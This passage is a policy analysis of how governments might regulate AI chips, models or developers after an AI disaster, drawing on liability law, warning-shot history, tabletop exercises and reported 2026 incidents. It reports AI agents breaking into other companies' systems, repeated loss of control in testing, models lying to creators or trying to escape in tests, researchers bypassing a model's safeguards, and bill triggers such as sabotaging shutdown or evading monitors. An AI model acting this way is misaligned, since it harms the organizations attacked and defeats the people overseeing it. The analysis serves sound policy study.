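Some changes don't need legislation. The Commission can revise its guidelines on what counts as a serious incident. In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act may add reporting requirements by regulation, under the text the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of who and what the law covers, but the legislature would have to act on them.

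New York and Illinois could also build a licensing system from their disclosure rules for AI developers. From 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a statement that mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing. After a disaster, legislators could require developers to pass a safety test before they can file.

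Congress could override these state laws. The law firm Crowell & Moring argues in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that the three states have essentially created a national framework, but SB 53 itself yields to federal law. A federal statute passed after a disaster could replace the state duties with stricter or weaker ones, and either version would still regulate models rather than chips.

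### Governments that cannot redesign a chip

Most governments would depend on foreign companies to carry out a chip mandate. Suppose the hospitals were in a country that designs no AI chips. Its parliament could ban imports of chips without location verification, or refuse permits to data centres that use them, but the country could not produce a compliant chip itself. If manufacturers thought the market too small to justify a special version, the import rule would stop the country from buying new AI chips. The EU would have more bargaining power because it is a large customer, but it would still have to wait for manufacturers to redesign their chips.

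A model rule suits these governments better. Developers serve customers across borders over the internet, and a government can make access to customers in its country conditional on testing or reporting, even if the chips are in another country and its import rules would not apply to them. New York's law already takes roughly this approach. It covers frontier models that operate even partly in the state, wherever the developer trained them.

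China has companies that design AI chips, so it has more choice over where to place rules, but the rules that Zhang and colleagues describe fall mainly on companies that provide AI services. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion or mobilize people have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The national emergency plan of February 2025 added "artificial intelligence security" incidents to a list of dangers that call for monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued in September 2025 sort AI incidents into four levels of severity and recommend that providers monitor their models' inputs and outputs.

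The plan shows that Chinese leaders are preparing for AI emergencies, but it doesn't settle what they would require afterwards. Zhang and colleagues note that existing Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers commit in advance to safeguards for models that reach a dangerous level of capability. They also want companies that supply computing power to watch for AI systems copying themselves and cut off those systems' access, which data centres could do with the chips they have.

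China's response to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, is a small example of this pattern. In early 2026, after the agent had spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments, central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. They cited data security, and the national cybersecurity response team warned that the agent could misread instructions and delete important emails or production data. The restrictions applied to the software and the organizations using it. No disaster had occurred, so the case is weak evidence of how far Beijing would go after one.

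### Making the developer pay

Courts could also make developers pay for a disaster without any new safety law, on the principle that a company should pay for the harm its product causes. If patients died after an AI agent disabled a hospital's systems, their families could argue that the developer had released a defective model or had failed to take reasonable care. Neither argument depends on which chips the agent ran on, and the chip maker could answer that its product had calculated correctly.

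Legislators have so far avoided making such claims easier. SB 53 does not make developers liable for harm that others cause with their models, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out. Senator Scott Wiener ended one message announcing amendments to the bill with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. But SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts all leave victims' rights under other laws intact, although neither of the latter two creates a right for victims to sue over a breach of the act itself. Under New York's act, a large developer may still argue that another person or factor was responsible.

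That defence would matter most in a case of misuse. A court would have to decide whether the attacker's crime relieved the developer of responsibility, and how much the model had added to what the attacker could already do. In a loss-of-control incident, the developer would have no criminal to blame, so its position would be weaker.

Criminal law could apply to developers too. The Institute for Law & AI sees a plausible case for applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to companies whose agents break into other people's computers. Courts would first have to settle difficult questions about intent. The institute wants Congress to extend the law explicitly to developers and deployers who recklessly cause such break-ins, which would take a short amendment.

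Unlike legislation, lawsuits can go ahead after a disaster while Congress is deadlocked. But they are slow, and the damages might exceed what a small developer could pay. A large judgment could still push the whole industry to test more, because other developers would know what a similar failure might cost them.

### Developers beyond the law's reach

The main objection to rules on AI models is that they bind only companies within a government's jurisdiction. A hostile state would ignore a reporting requirement, and a developer cannot recall a model whose weights other people have downloaded.

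Training a frontier model takes so much money and computing power that few companies do it, and most of them are within some government's reach. MultiState named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the companies the RAISE Act would cover. All five are American, with offices, staff and assets that American courts can reach. Beijing has at least as much power over Chinese developers. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance in December 2024. Together, Washington and Beijing could regulate most frontier companies, though a third country harmed by one of those companies' models would have less influence.

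This reply may weaken as training becomes more efficient. The Institute for Law & AI expects that models trained with less than 10^26 operations will soon be more capable than today's best, so developers that the state laws don't cover could become a concern. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may eventually pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

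The reply is also more convincing for loss of control than for misuse. An attacker can look for a model outside the rules, much as a buyer avoiding a chip mandate can look for older chips. Loss of control happens to whoever is running the model, and the companies running the most capable models are the easiest for regulators to find.

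## The case that an incident would change little or speed development up

A government might respond to an AI disaster without restricting chips or models. It could repair the damage and pursue the attackers without changing the law, or it could conclude that it needs more powerful AI to defend itself. People who expect this are mostly responding to a common hope in AI governance that a "warning shot" will persuade politicians to restrict AI. A warning shot is an AI event, short of irreversible catastrophe, that makes people worry about worse ones. Some of the sceptics also want strict limits on AI, and fear that their allies are waiting for a disaster instead of trying to persuade people now.

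### What earlier warning shots produced

People often cite Chernobyl as a warning shot that worked. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had negotiated two binding conventions, on early notification of nuclear accidents and on assistance after them. Other alarming events had mixed results.

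| Event | International result | What helped or got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | No treaty; voluntary safety reviews by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The harm stayed inside the United States, which could fix its own rules |
| Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A UN framework and substitute chemicals already existed, and Washington backed a strong treaty |
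| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two binding conventions | The fallout crossed borders from a known source, and the IAEA could convene both sides of the Cold War |
| COVID-19 pandemic | A treaty in 2025, without the United States or direct enforcement | Governments disputed the origin of the virus, and the United States and China distrusted each other |

Governments reached binding agreements most readily when an institution with technical experts and diplomatic standing already existed, the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, the main governments had compatible interests, and someone had a workable solution ready. An AI disaster today would probably meet few of these conditions. No international AI body has the IAEA's mix of expertise and power to convene rivals, and investigators might struggle to decide whether to blame the model, the company that deployed it or the person who misused it.

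This is only a rough guide, because it comes from a few famous cases that people in AI governance already often cited. The sceptics also derived the conditions from these cases, so they can't serve as an independent test. Severity alone isn't enough. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same top rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA could still convene governments, but they agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

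The bigger problem with applying the comparison to chip mandates is that it counts only international agreements as success. By that standard Three Mile Island was a failure, even though American regulators reformed operator training and emergency planning after it. The nuclear industry also set up its own inspection body within the year, which became the model for an international body after Chernobyl. Congress can pass a chip mandate without a treaty, so the historical record is a stronger argument against worldwide controls on computing power than against a law like the Chip Security Act.

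The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the closest thing to a warning shot in AI itself, although it demonstrated a capability rather than causing comparable harm. Afterwards, several governments set up AI safety institutes, and European legislators amended their draft AI Act. The international summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 produced only a non-binding declaration.

### Tests that an AI disaster might fail

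An event will prompt a strong response only if it comes early enough to matter, is vivid, sudden and surprising, and leads people to blame AI and turn against further AI development. Somebody must also have a response ready. Sceptics have applied these tests to the most commonly proposed warning shots and found weaknesses in each.

Even after an event as vivid as an AI-assisted pandemic, it would be hard to prove that AI had made the difference. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and AI's role would be harder to establish than a pandemic's origin. The AI's developer might not have kept the relevant records, or might prefer to hide them. Doctors and vaccine researchers would meanwhile be using AI to fight the disease, so the public might come to see AI as helping to end the pandemic.

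Military uses of AI are spreading gradually and partly in secret. In 2017, the US military began developing its Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help find targets. An estimated 80,000 personnel now use it. A state that gains an advantage from such a system has little reason to give it up. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30%, which is more likely to increase demand for robots than to start a campaign against them.

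Some cyberattacks get much more public attention than others. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did not reach the pipeline's control systems, but the company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved. An AI agent that closed hospitals would attract at least as much attention.

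The public could also get used to such attacks. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) suggests that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as companies and governments build AI into complex systems. If each attack were only slightly worse than the last, perhaps none would be sudden or rare enough to count as a focusing event in Birkland's sense.

However, the sceptics who devised these tests want governments to halt the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They would count almost any lesser response, including a chip mandate, as a failure. Their tests also require people to turn against AI development, but some mandates could pass without that. A legislator can vote for location checks on exported chips because the checks might help American AI companies stay ahead.

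### Why a clear disaster might not lead to restrictions

Suppose an AI agent disables a hospital network. The news might arrive piecemeal, with one hospital reporting a power cut and another a faulty software update, while each hospital's lawyers favour whichever explanation protects their client. By the time investigators identify the agent, many people may have settled on another cause or lost interest. Those who accept the finding will interpret it through what they already believe. People who fear losing control of AI will take it as confirmation, while people who think hospitals neglect computer security will want to spend more on security.

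In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall people arguing around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI models have since done both in tests, and they write that the response was roughly "a collective shrug". But those tests killed nobody, so this response is weak evidence of how people would react to a disaster.

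A study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues, which brought together people who disagreed about AI risk, gives some idea of how firmly people hold their views on it. The sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 0.1%, and expected to raise it only to 0.25% after a series of escalating AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. A politician could still want to prevent another 100,000 deaths while dismissing the risk of extinction.

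AI companies could also present a disaster as a reason to build better AI. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to create a devastating biological weapon. The companies might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to develop AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might add that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick.

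Smaller incidents have already led companies to argue that defenders need AI. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. After disrupting a cyber operation in 2025 that had used its Claude model, Anthropic argued that the abilities the attackers had exploited also made Claude crucial for defence.

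The argument has some merit, because a hospital under attack from AI agents may need AI to keep up. A government can both buy defensive AI and regulate developers. But legislators have limited time, and they can more easily support a company that offers to protect their local hospital next month than one that asks for patience with a new regulator.

The third mechanism is a race between countries. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It injured nobody, but it alarmed Americans because a rival had reached orbit first, and the United States expanded its own space, missile and science programmes in response. An event that revealed a Chinese lead in AI might similarly lead the United States to speed up AI development.

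*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six exercises at RAND that tested a similar situation. Participants learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build, within 12 months, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Participants who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American development or counter China's. Those who worried most about humanity's safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

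An accident inside an American company would be a poor match for Sputnik, because no rival would have achieved anything. A Chinese cyberattack that relied on AI would be a much closer match. Even then, a race with China wouldn't necessarily rule out chip mandates, because a government could pay for more data centres at home and still require location checks on the chips it exported.

### The objection to laws written for one event

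Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported on the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require companies to be able to slow or shut down their powerful models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so.

Adam Thierer, a fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, told Reason that this was the wrong response to the incident. He said that, by most accounts, the system had done what its operators told it to do and had found security flaws along the way. He thought officials were very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough to stop a similar break-in, and more likely to misuse it or create unforeseen problems. Companies might also do only enough to meet the government's minimum standard instead of competing on safety.

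Thierer also expects the bill to put American developers at a disadvantage, because American law doesn't bind Chinese ones. He compares the bill with the years of approvals that he believes held back America's commercial drone industry. He also fears that a government could abuse the power to switch off an information system. In Reason, he described Colorado's AI law as a rushed attempt at regulation that left legislators scrambling to fix their own mistakes. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) is blunter and traces the idea of a kill switch to science fiction.

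The point about fit is the strongest of these and applies even more to chips. A hasty rule on AI models would at least regulate the company whose model escaped, while a location check on exported chips would have done nothing about the Hugging Face break-in. But Thierer's argument is about whether such laws would work, and Congress sometimes passes laws that don't. It helps predict the outcome only if enough legislators agree with him, or if companies use his arguments to delay a vote until the alarm has passed.

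### What officials did in simulated crises

There appears to be no published survey or forecast in which officials say whether an AI disaster would lead them to support chip mandates, model rules or neither. The nearest evidence comes from tabletop exercises, in which participants discuss how they would handle an invented crisis.

The most relevant exercises imagine a loss of control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour exercises that RAND ran starting in spring 2025. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. They heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they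 learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

Participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war that called for an assertive response. If the AI agents were acting alone, they wanted to work with China to stop the agents spreading. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. They supported some measures in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In every exercise, at least some participants argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, and wanted plans to develop and deploy it quickly. This somewhat supports the prediction that a disaster would speed up AI development.

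Participants in all four exercises also wanted to be able to shut down dangerous robots, drones and similar equipment, and some suggested building physical switches into them. Smith and colleagues record no proposal for a mechanism in AI chips. Participants seem to have thought first of the machines doing the damage, although the attack depended just as much on the chips running the agents.

The exercises have limits as forecasts. Of the 50 participants, only 17 were current or former government officials, and one group of 12 included only one such official. The organizers mostly invited people who already worked on AI or national security, and told them to advise the president during an emergency. A legislator considering a bill six months later would face different questions and hear from more lobbyists. The absence of chip mechanisms from the exercises is therefore only modest evidence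 against a mandate.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 participants faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. They most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. Their recommendations depended on several questions, including whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people trying to build weapons.

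Governments that have invested heavily in a national AI company may also hesitate to impose even a rule on its models. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. But the officials also discussed using the attention and money from the crisis to make lasting improvements.

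Other exercises have mostly been practice in coordination, and the two described here were not designed to choose a new law. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), more than 50 experts from governments and companies spent four hours on a simulated incident in June 2024. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) organized it, and its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists objectives such as finding opportunities to share information and examining how companies respond. In a simulation described in IST's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company and were then asked to coordinate the responses of different agencies.

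Members of Congress from two House committees also took part in a game, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, ran on 21 July 2026. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how a bipartisan group played Washington in a crisis over Taiwan, while an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and past hacking operations played Beijing. The agent attacked ports first and later the software that schedules cargo. CSIS recommended more such games, better information sharing and grants for state and local cyberdefence. The game shows how easily an AI crisis becomes a discussion of defence against China. It can't show how the same members would respond to an AI accident, because the opponent was a hostile state and the conclusions were the think tank's own.

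### How preparation could change the outcome

Many people who doubt that a disaster alone would lead to strong rules think it could if supporters prepared for it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks, but some American officials already wanted to overthrow its government, and the attacks gave them the opportunity. By the same logic, a minor AI disaster could lead to severe restrictions on superintelligence research if people in government already wanted them.

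Yudkowsky and Soares give the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of an opportunity that nobody was ready to take. Scientists disagreed about whether a laboratory accident had caused it, and even the possibility might have justified banning the riskiest experiments on viruses. Yet as of August 2025, the two wrote, such research continued largely unrestricted around the world, and the issue had become more politicized.

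Besides having a bill ready, as Kingdon's theory would recommend, advocates can explain beforehand what kind of event would be a warning, so that the public recognizes it. They can also ask sceptical officials to say now what evidence would change their minds, which makes that evidence harder to dismiss later. The European exercises suggest that this would help, because without agreed thresholds the participants spent time debating what kind of crisis they faced. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends practical steps that don't depend on a disaster, such as better protection for model weights. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, based on an exercise co-hosted with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025, urges governments to start assessing the most difficult scenarios immediately.

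The ozone treaty is the best historical support for this view. Chemists warned in 1974 that common refrigerants could damage the ozone layer, and the industry resisted regulation for about a decade. By the time scientists found the ozone hole, diplomats had a framework for a treaty, and DuPont, a leading manufacturer, had profitable substitutes to sell. The discovery added urgency as the largest opponents were losing their reason to object.

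The preparation argument is hard to disprove, since its supporters can explain any failure by saying that people hadn't prepared enough. Anyone can also prepare, and companies that sell AI for cyberdefence will have products to offer on the day of an attack, while tamper-resistant chip mechanisms still need years of development.

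## What governments did after the AI agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, two American companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems. Nobody is known to have died, so the incidents were far smaller than the disasters most of this debate is about. But they alarmed the public and gave legislators a reason to act. The responses up to December are the closest thing to a test of whether governments would regulate chips, models or neither.

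The best-known incident is the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents had done it, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The agents also got into a customer's account at Modal, another technology company. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

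More cases came out in the autumn. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint in a later lawsuit. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face breach.

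### How export controls took two models offline

The fastest government intervention of the year came before any of these disclosures. In June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored access.

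Officials restricted the models with the kind of controls they already used on chips, and the models went offline without a new law or any change to a chip. The episode suggests that even an administration that dislikes AI regulation will quickly restrict a model if it sees a threat to national security.

Export control has a weakness as an emergency power, though, because a developer that could verify nationality would have been free to keep serving Americans, including any who wanted to misuse the model. Congressman Ted Lieu complained that Commerce had to "awkwardly" invoke an export law and cited the episode as one reason to give the government a clear power to shut models down, according to MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue*.

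### What Washington was already planning in July

Some of the measures announced in July were under way before the Hugging Face breach became public, although they look like responses to it. The White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for security flaws discovered by AI, on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. On 17 July, before OpenAI had admitted its role in the breach, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent body to vet AI models, similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

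Until then, the federal government had relied on voluntary testing and resisted binding rules. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to unreleased models, but the White House shelved an order that would have set up a formal but voluntary review before release (Lau and Frame, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The administration had also tried to stop states from acting. In February it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

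Congress moved faster after OpenAI's admission, at least in introducing bills. Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act the same day. It would create a framework for testing frontier models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act followed two days later. Legislators rarely draft complex bills that quickly, so the sponsors probably already had much of the text, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

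### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would cover a system only if the computing power used to develop it cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. Because the computing threshold is in dollars, a developer could do more training without crossing it as computing gets cheaper.

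Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from processing requests, cut off users, disable particular capabilities, reduce the computing power it gets, or shut it down completely. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the kinds of incident that would allow the government to intervene:

- a model sabotages an instruction to shut down, or ignores instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting;
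- it hides its capabilities or actions from monitoring systems, or subverts those systems;
- it changes its own safety restrictions without permission, or gains unauthorized access to its own weights;
- it pursues a goal that its developer never intended;
- its unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

Most of these require no damage at all. Even the last is easier to meet than California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

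The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the orders through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. An order would have to be proportionate to the danger, so officials might first tell a company to limit access or disable one capability. The company would carry out the order itself. Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers, but could check compliance through audits, operating data and on-site inspections. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, though the request would not suspend the order, and could later go to a federal appeals court.

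The fines are much larger than those in the state laws. A company that failed to maintain the required controls could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company that barely met the revenue test would lose a full year's revenue from the system in 25 days. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident.

The bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A commercial agent that disabled a hospital network against its developer's intentions would be a better fit for the bill's terms. The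 case would be less clear if the agent had attacked the hospitals on criminals' instructions, because the bill's triggers mostly describe loss of control.

Critics have objected to who would hold the shutdown power and to the power itself. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, calls it a "catch" that the Trump administration would decide when to shut models down. Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder, argued that AI agents could not yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and that policymakers should require monitoring instead. A monitoring requirement would still regulate AI models, so this disagreement is about which duty developers should have.

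### Competing bills in Congress

The other leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It grew out of a draft they published in June, before the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require audits of frontier developers and create a senior Commerce Department post for AI security. The official in that post could license independent organizations to assess companies. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

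The breach had more effect on the debate over the FRONTIER Act than on the bill's original text. In August, Congressman Suhas Subramanyam pushed for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). But the bill would also prevent states from imposing their own requirements on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

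By September, the agents were only one source of alarm. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. Two days later, President Trump replied that industry leaders were asking for regulation that could bankrupt them, and he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". The House had one working week left before it broke for the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

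In September 2026, the Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, a bill by Louisiana Republican John Kennedy that would have made developers install a way for humans to shut their systems down, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked both of that month's attempts to fast-track AI safety bills. Although the Senate did not vote the bill down by blocking a fast track, a simple proposal with a Republican sponsor had failed to get through a Republican Senate about two months after a widely reported breach.

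Two new bills took very different approaches. The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop standards for finding AI agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them, and revoking their access. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach. The bill would help organizations that run agents or are attacked by them, but it would not give officials a way to shut down a model.

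*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could overthrow the government. Advanced AI development would stop until a new federal agency had written rules and procedures for reviewing models. A person who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty". Once development resumed, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced models and get approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

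Even this bill, the most restrictive of the group, mainly regulates developers and models. Its summary mentions export controls, which could cover chips, as one way to prevent superintelligence abroad, but it does not propose a mechanism inside the chips.

### Voluntary promises, subpoenas and a lawsuit

On 29 September, leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump on the safety of frontier models. By then, OpenAI had joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down and had paused training of its most capable models. A company can pause training in a day and resume it without anyone's permission.

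In October, the administration added a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. He promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around the end of January 2027. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic the same month for documents about recent security incidents. Unlike the accord, the subpoenas are legally binding, but they only require the companies to hand over evidence.

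The commission was in the odd position of investigating AI companies under existing consumer law while helping the administration resist new state laws. On 1 July it had voted to seek comment on a policy statement that some state AI laws must give way to federal rules, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes.

State officials also relied on existing law. Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers or interferes with a community. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*).

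California wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models and to make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If a court counted each of the 80 reported incidents as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, though it might count them differently. The order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter far more. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court had ruled on the claims by the end of November.

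Outside the United States, 20 governments and the European Union adopted "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" in September, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026). China issued the third version of its AI safety governance framework the same month. The joint call is weak evidence of what its signatories would enact, but its title shows that they thought controls should apply to frontier models.

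### What the responses bind

The table lists the main American responses. A few preceded the Hugging Face breach or had other causes.

| Date in 2026 | Response | What it binds | Status by the start of December |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Model | In force for part of June, then lifted |
| 21 July | Secure AI Development Act | Model and developer | Proposed |
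| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Model and developer | Proposed; in a House committee |
| July | FRONTIER Act | Developer | Proposed; Trahan is rewriting it |
| September | AI Emergency Button Act | Developer | Blocked in the Senate |
| September | Stop Rogue AI Act | Standards for organizations that use agents | Proposed |
| September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Model and developer | Proposed |
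| September | Florida's attempt to restrict OpenAI | Developer | Requested |
| 29 September | White House accord | Developer | Voluntary |
| October | Federal Trade Commission subpoenas | Developer | Issued; investigation continuing |
| 3 November | Local limits in 40 communities | Data centre | Approved by voters |
| 16 November | California's lawsuit | Developer | Before the court |

As their sponsors and the press describe them, none of these bills would require a mechanism in a chip. The Kill Switch Act comes closest, because it would require a company to be able to reduce the computing power a model gets, but a company can do that with the software that assigns work to its servers. CISA would have to define which companies, models and incidents the law covered. The bill's rules would be due within 90 days, which is far too soon for anyone to design a new chip.

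Chip legislation did gain support in the same months, but because of concern about China. After a scandal over the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading AI chip maker, and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, members of both parties tried to add export restrictions, including parts of the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. Location verification was already in a bill when the agents broke into Hugging Face, yet the prominent responses to that breach concerned shutdowns, testing and reporting. This contrast is the best evidence from 2026 that how people define a problem affects which existing proposal they choose.

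### Why 2026 was a mild and unusual test

Governments proposed many rules after the agent incidents but put almost none into force. The federal government's record up to December therefore best fits the prediction of little change, although its proposals fit the prediction of model rules. Both findings depend on the kind of incidents that occurred.

The most important difference is that no one is known to have died. A break-in at a technology company gives most voters no reason to fear for themselves and leaves no grieving families to testify before Congress. A deadly attack would create more pressure to pass something, but it is harder to say whether that pressure would also shift attention to chips. Legislators might pass the rules for AI models they already had, or decide that rules for developers were too weak.

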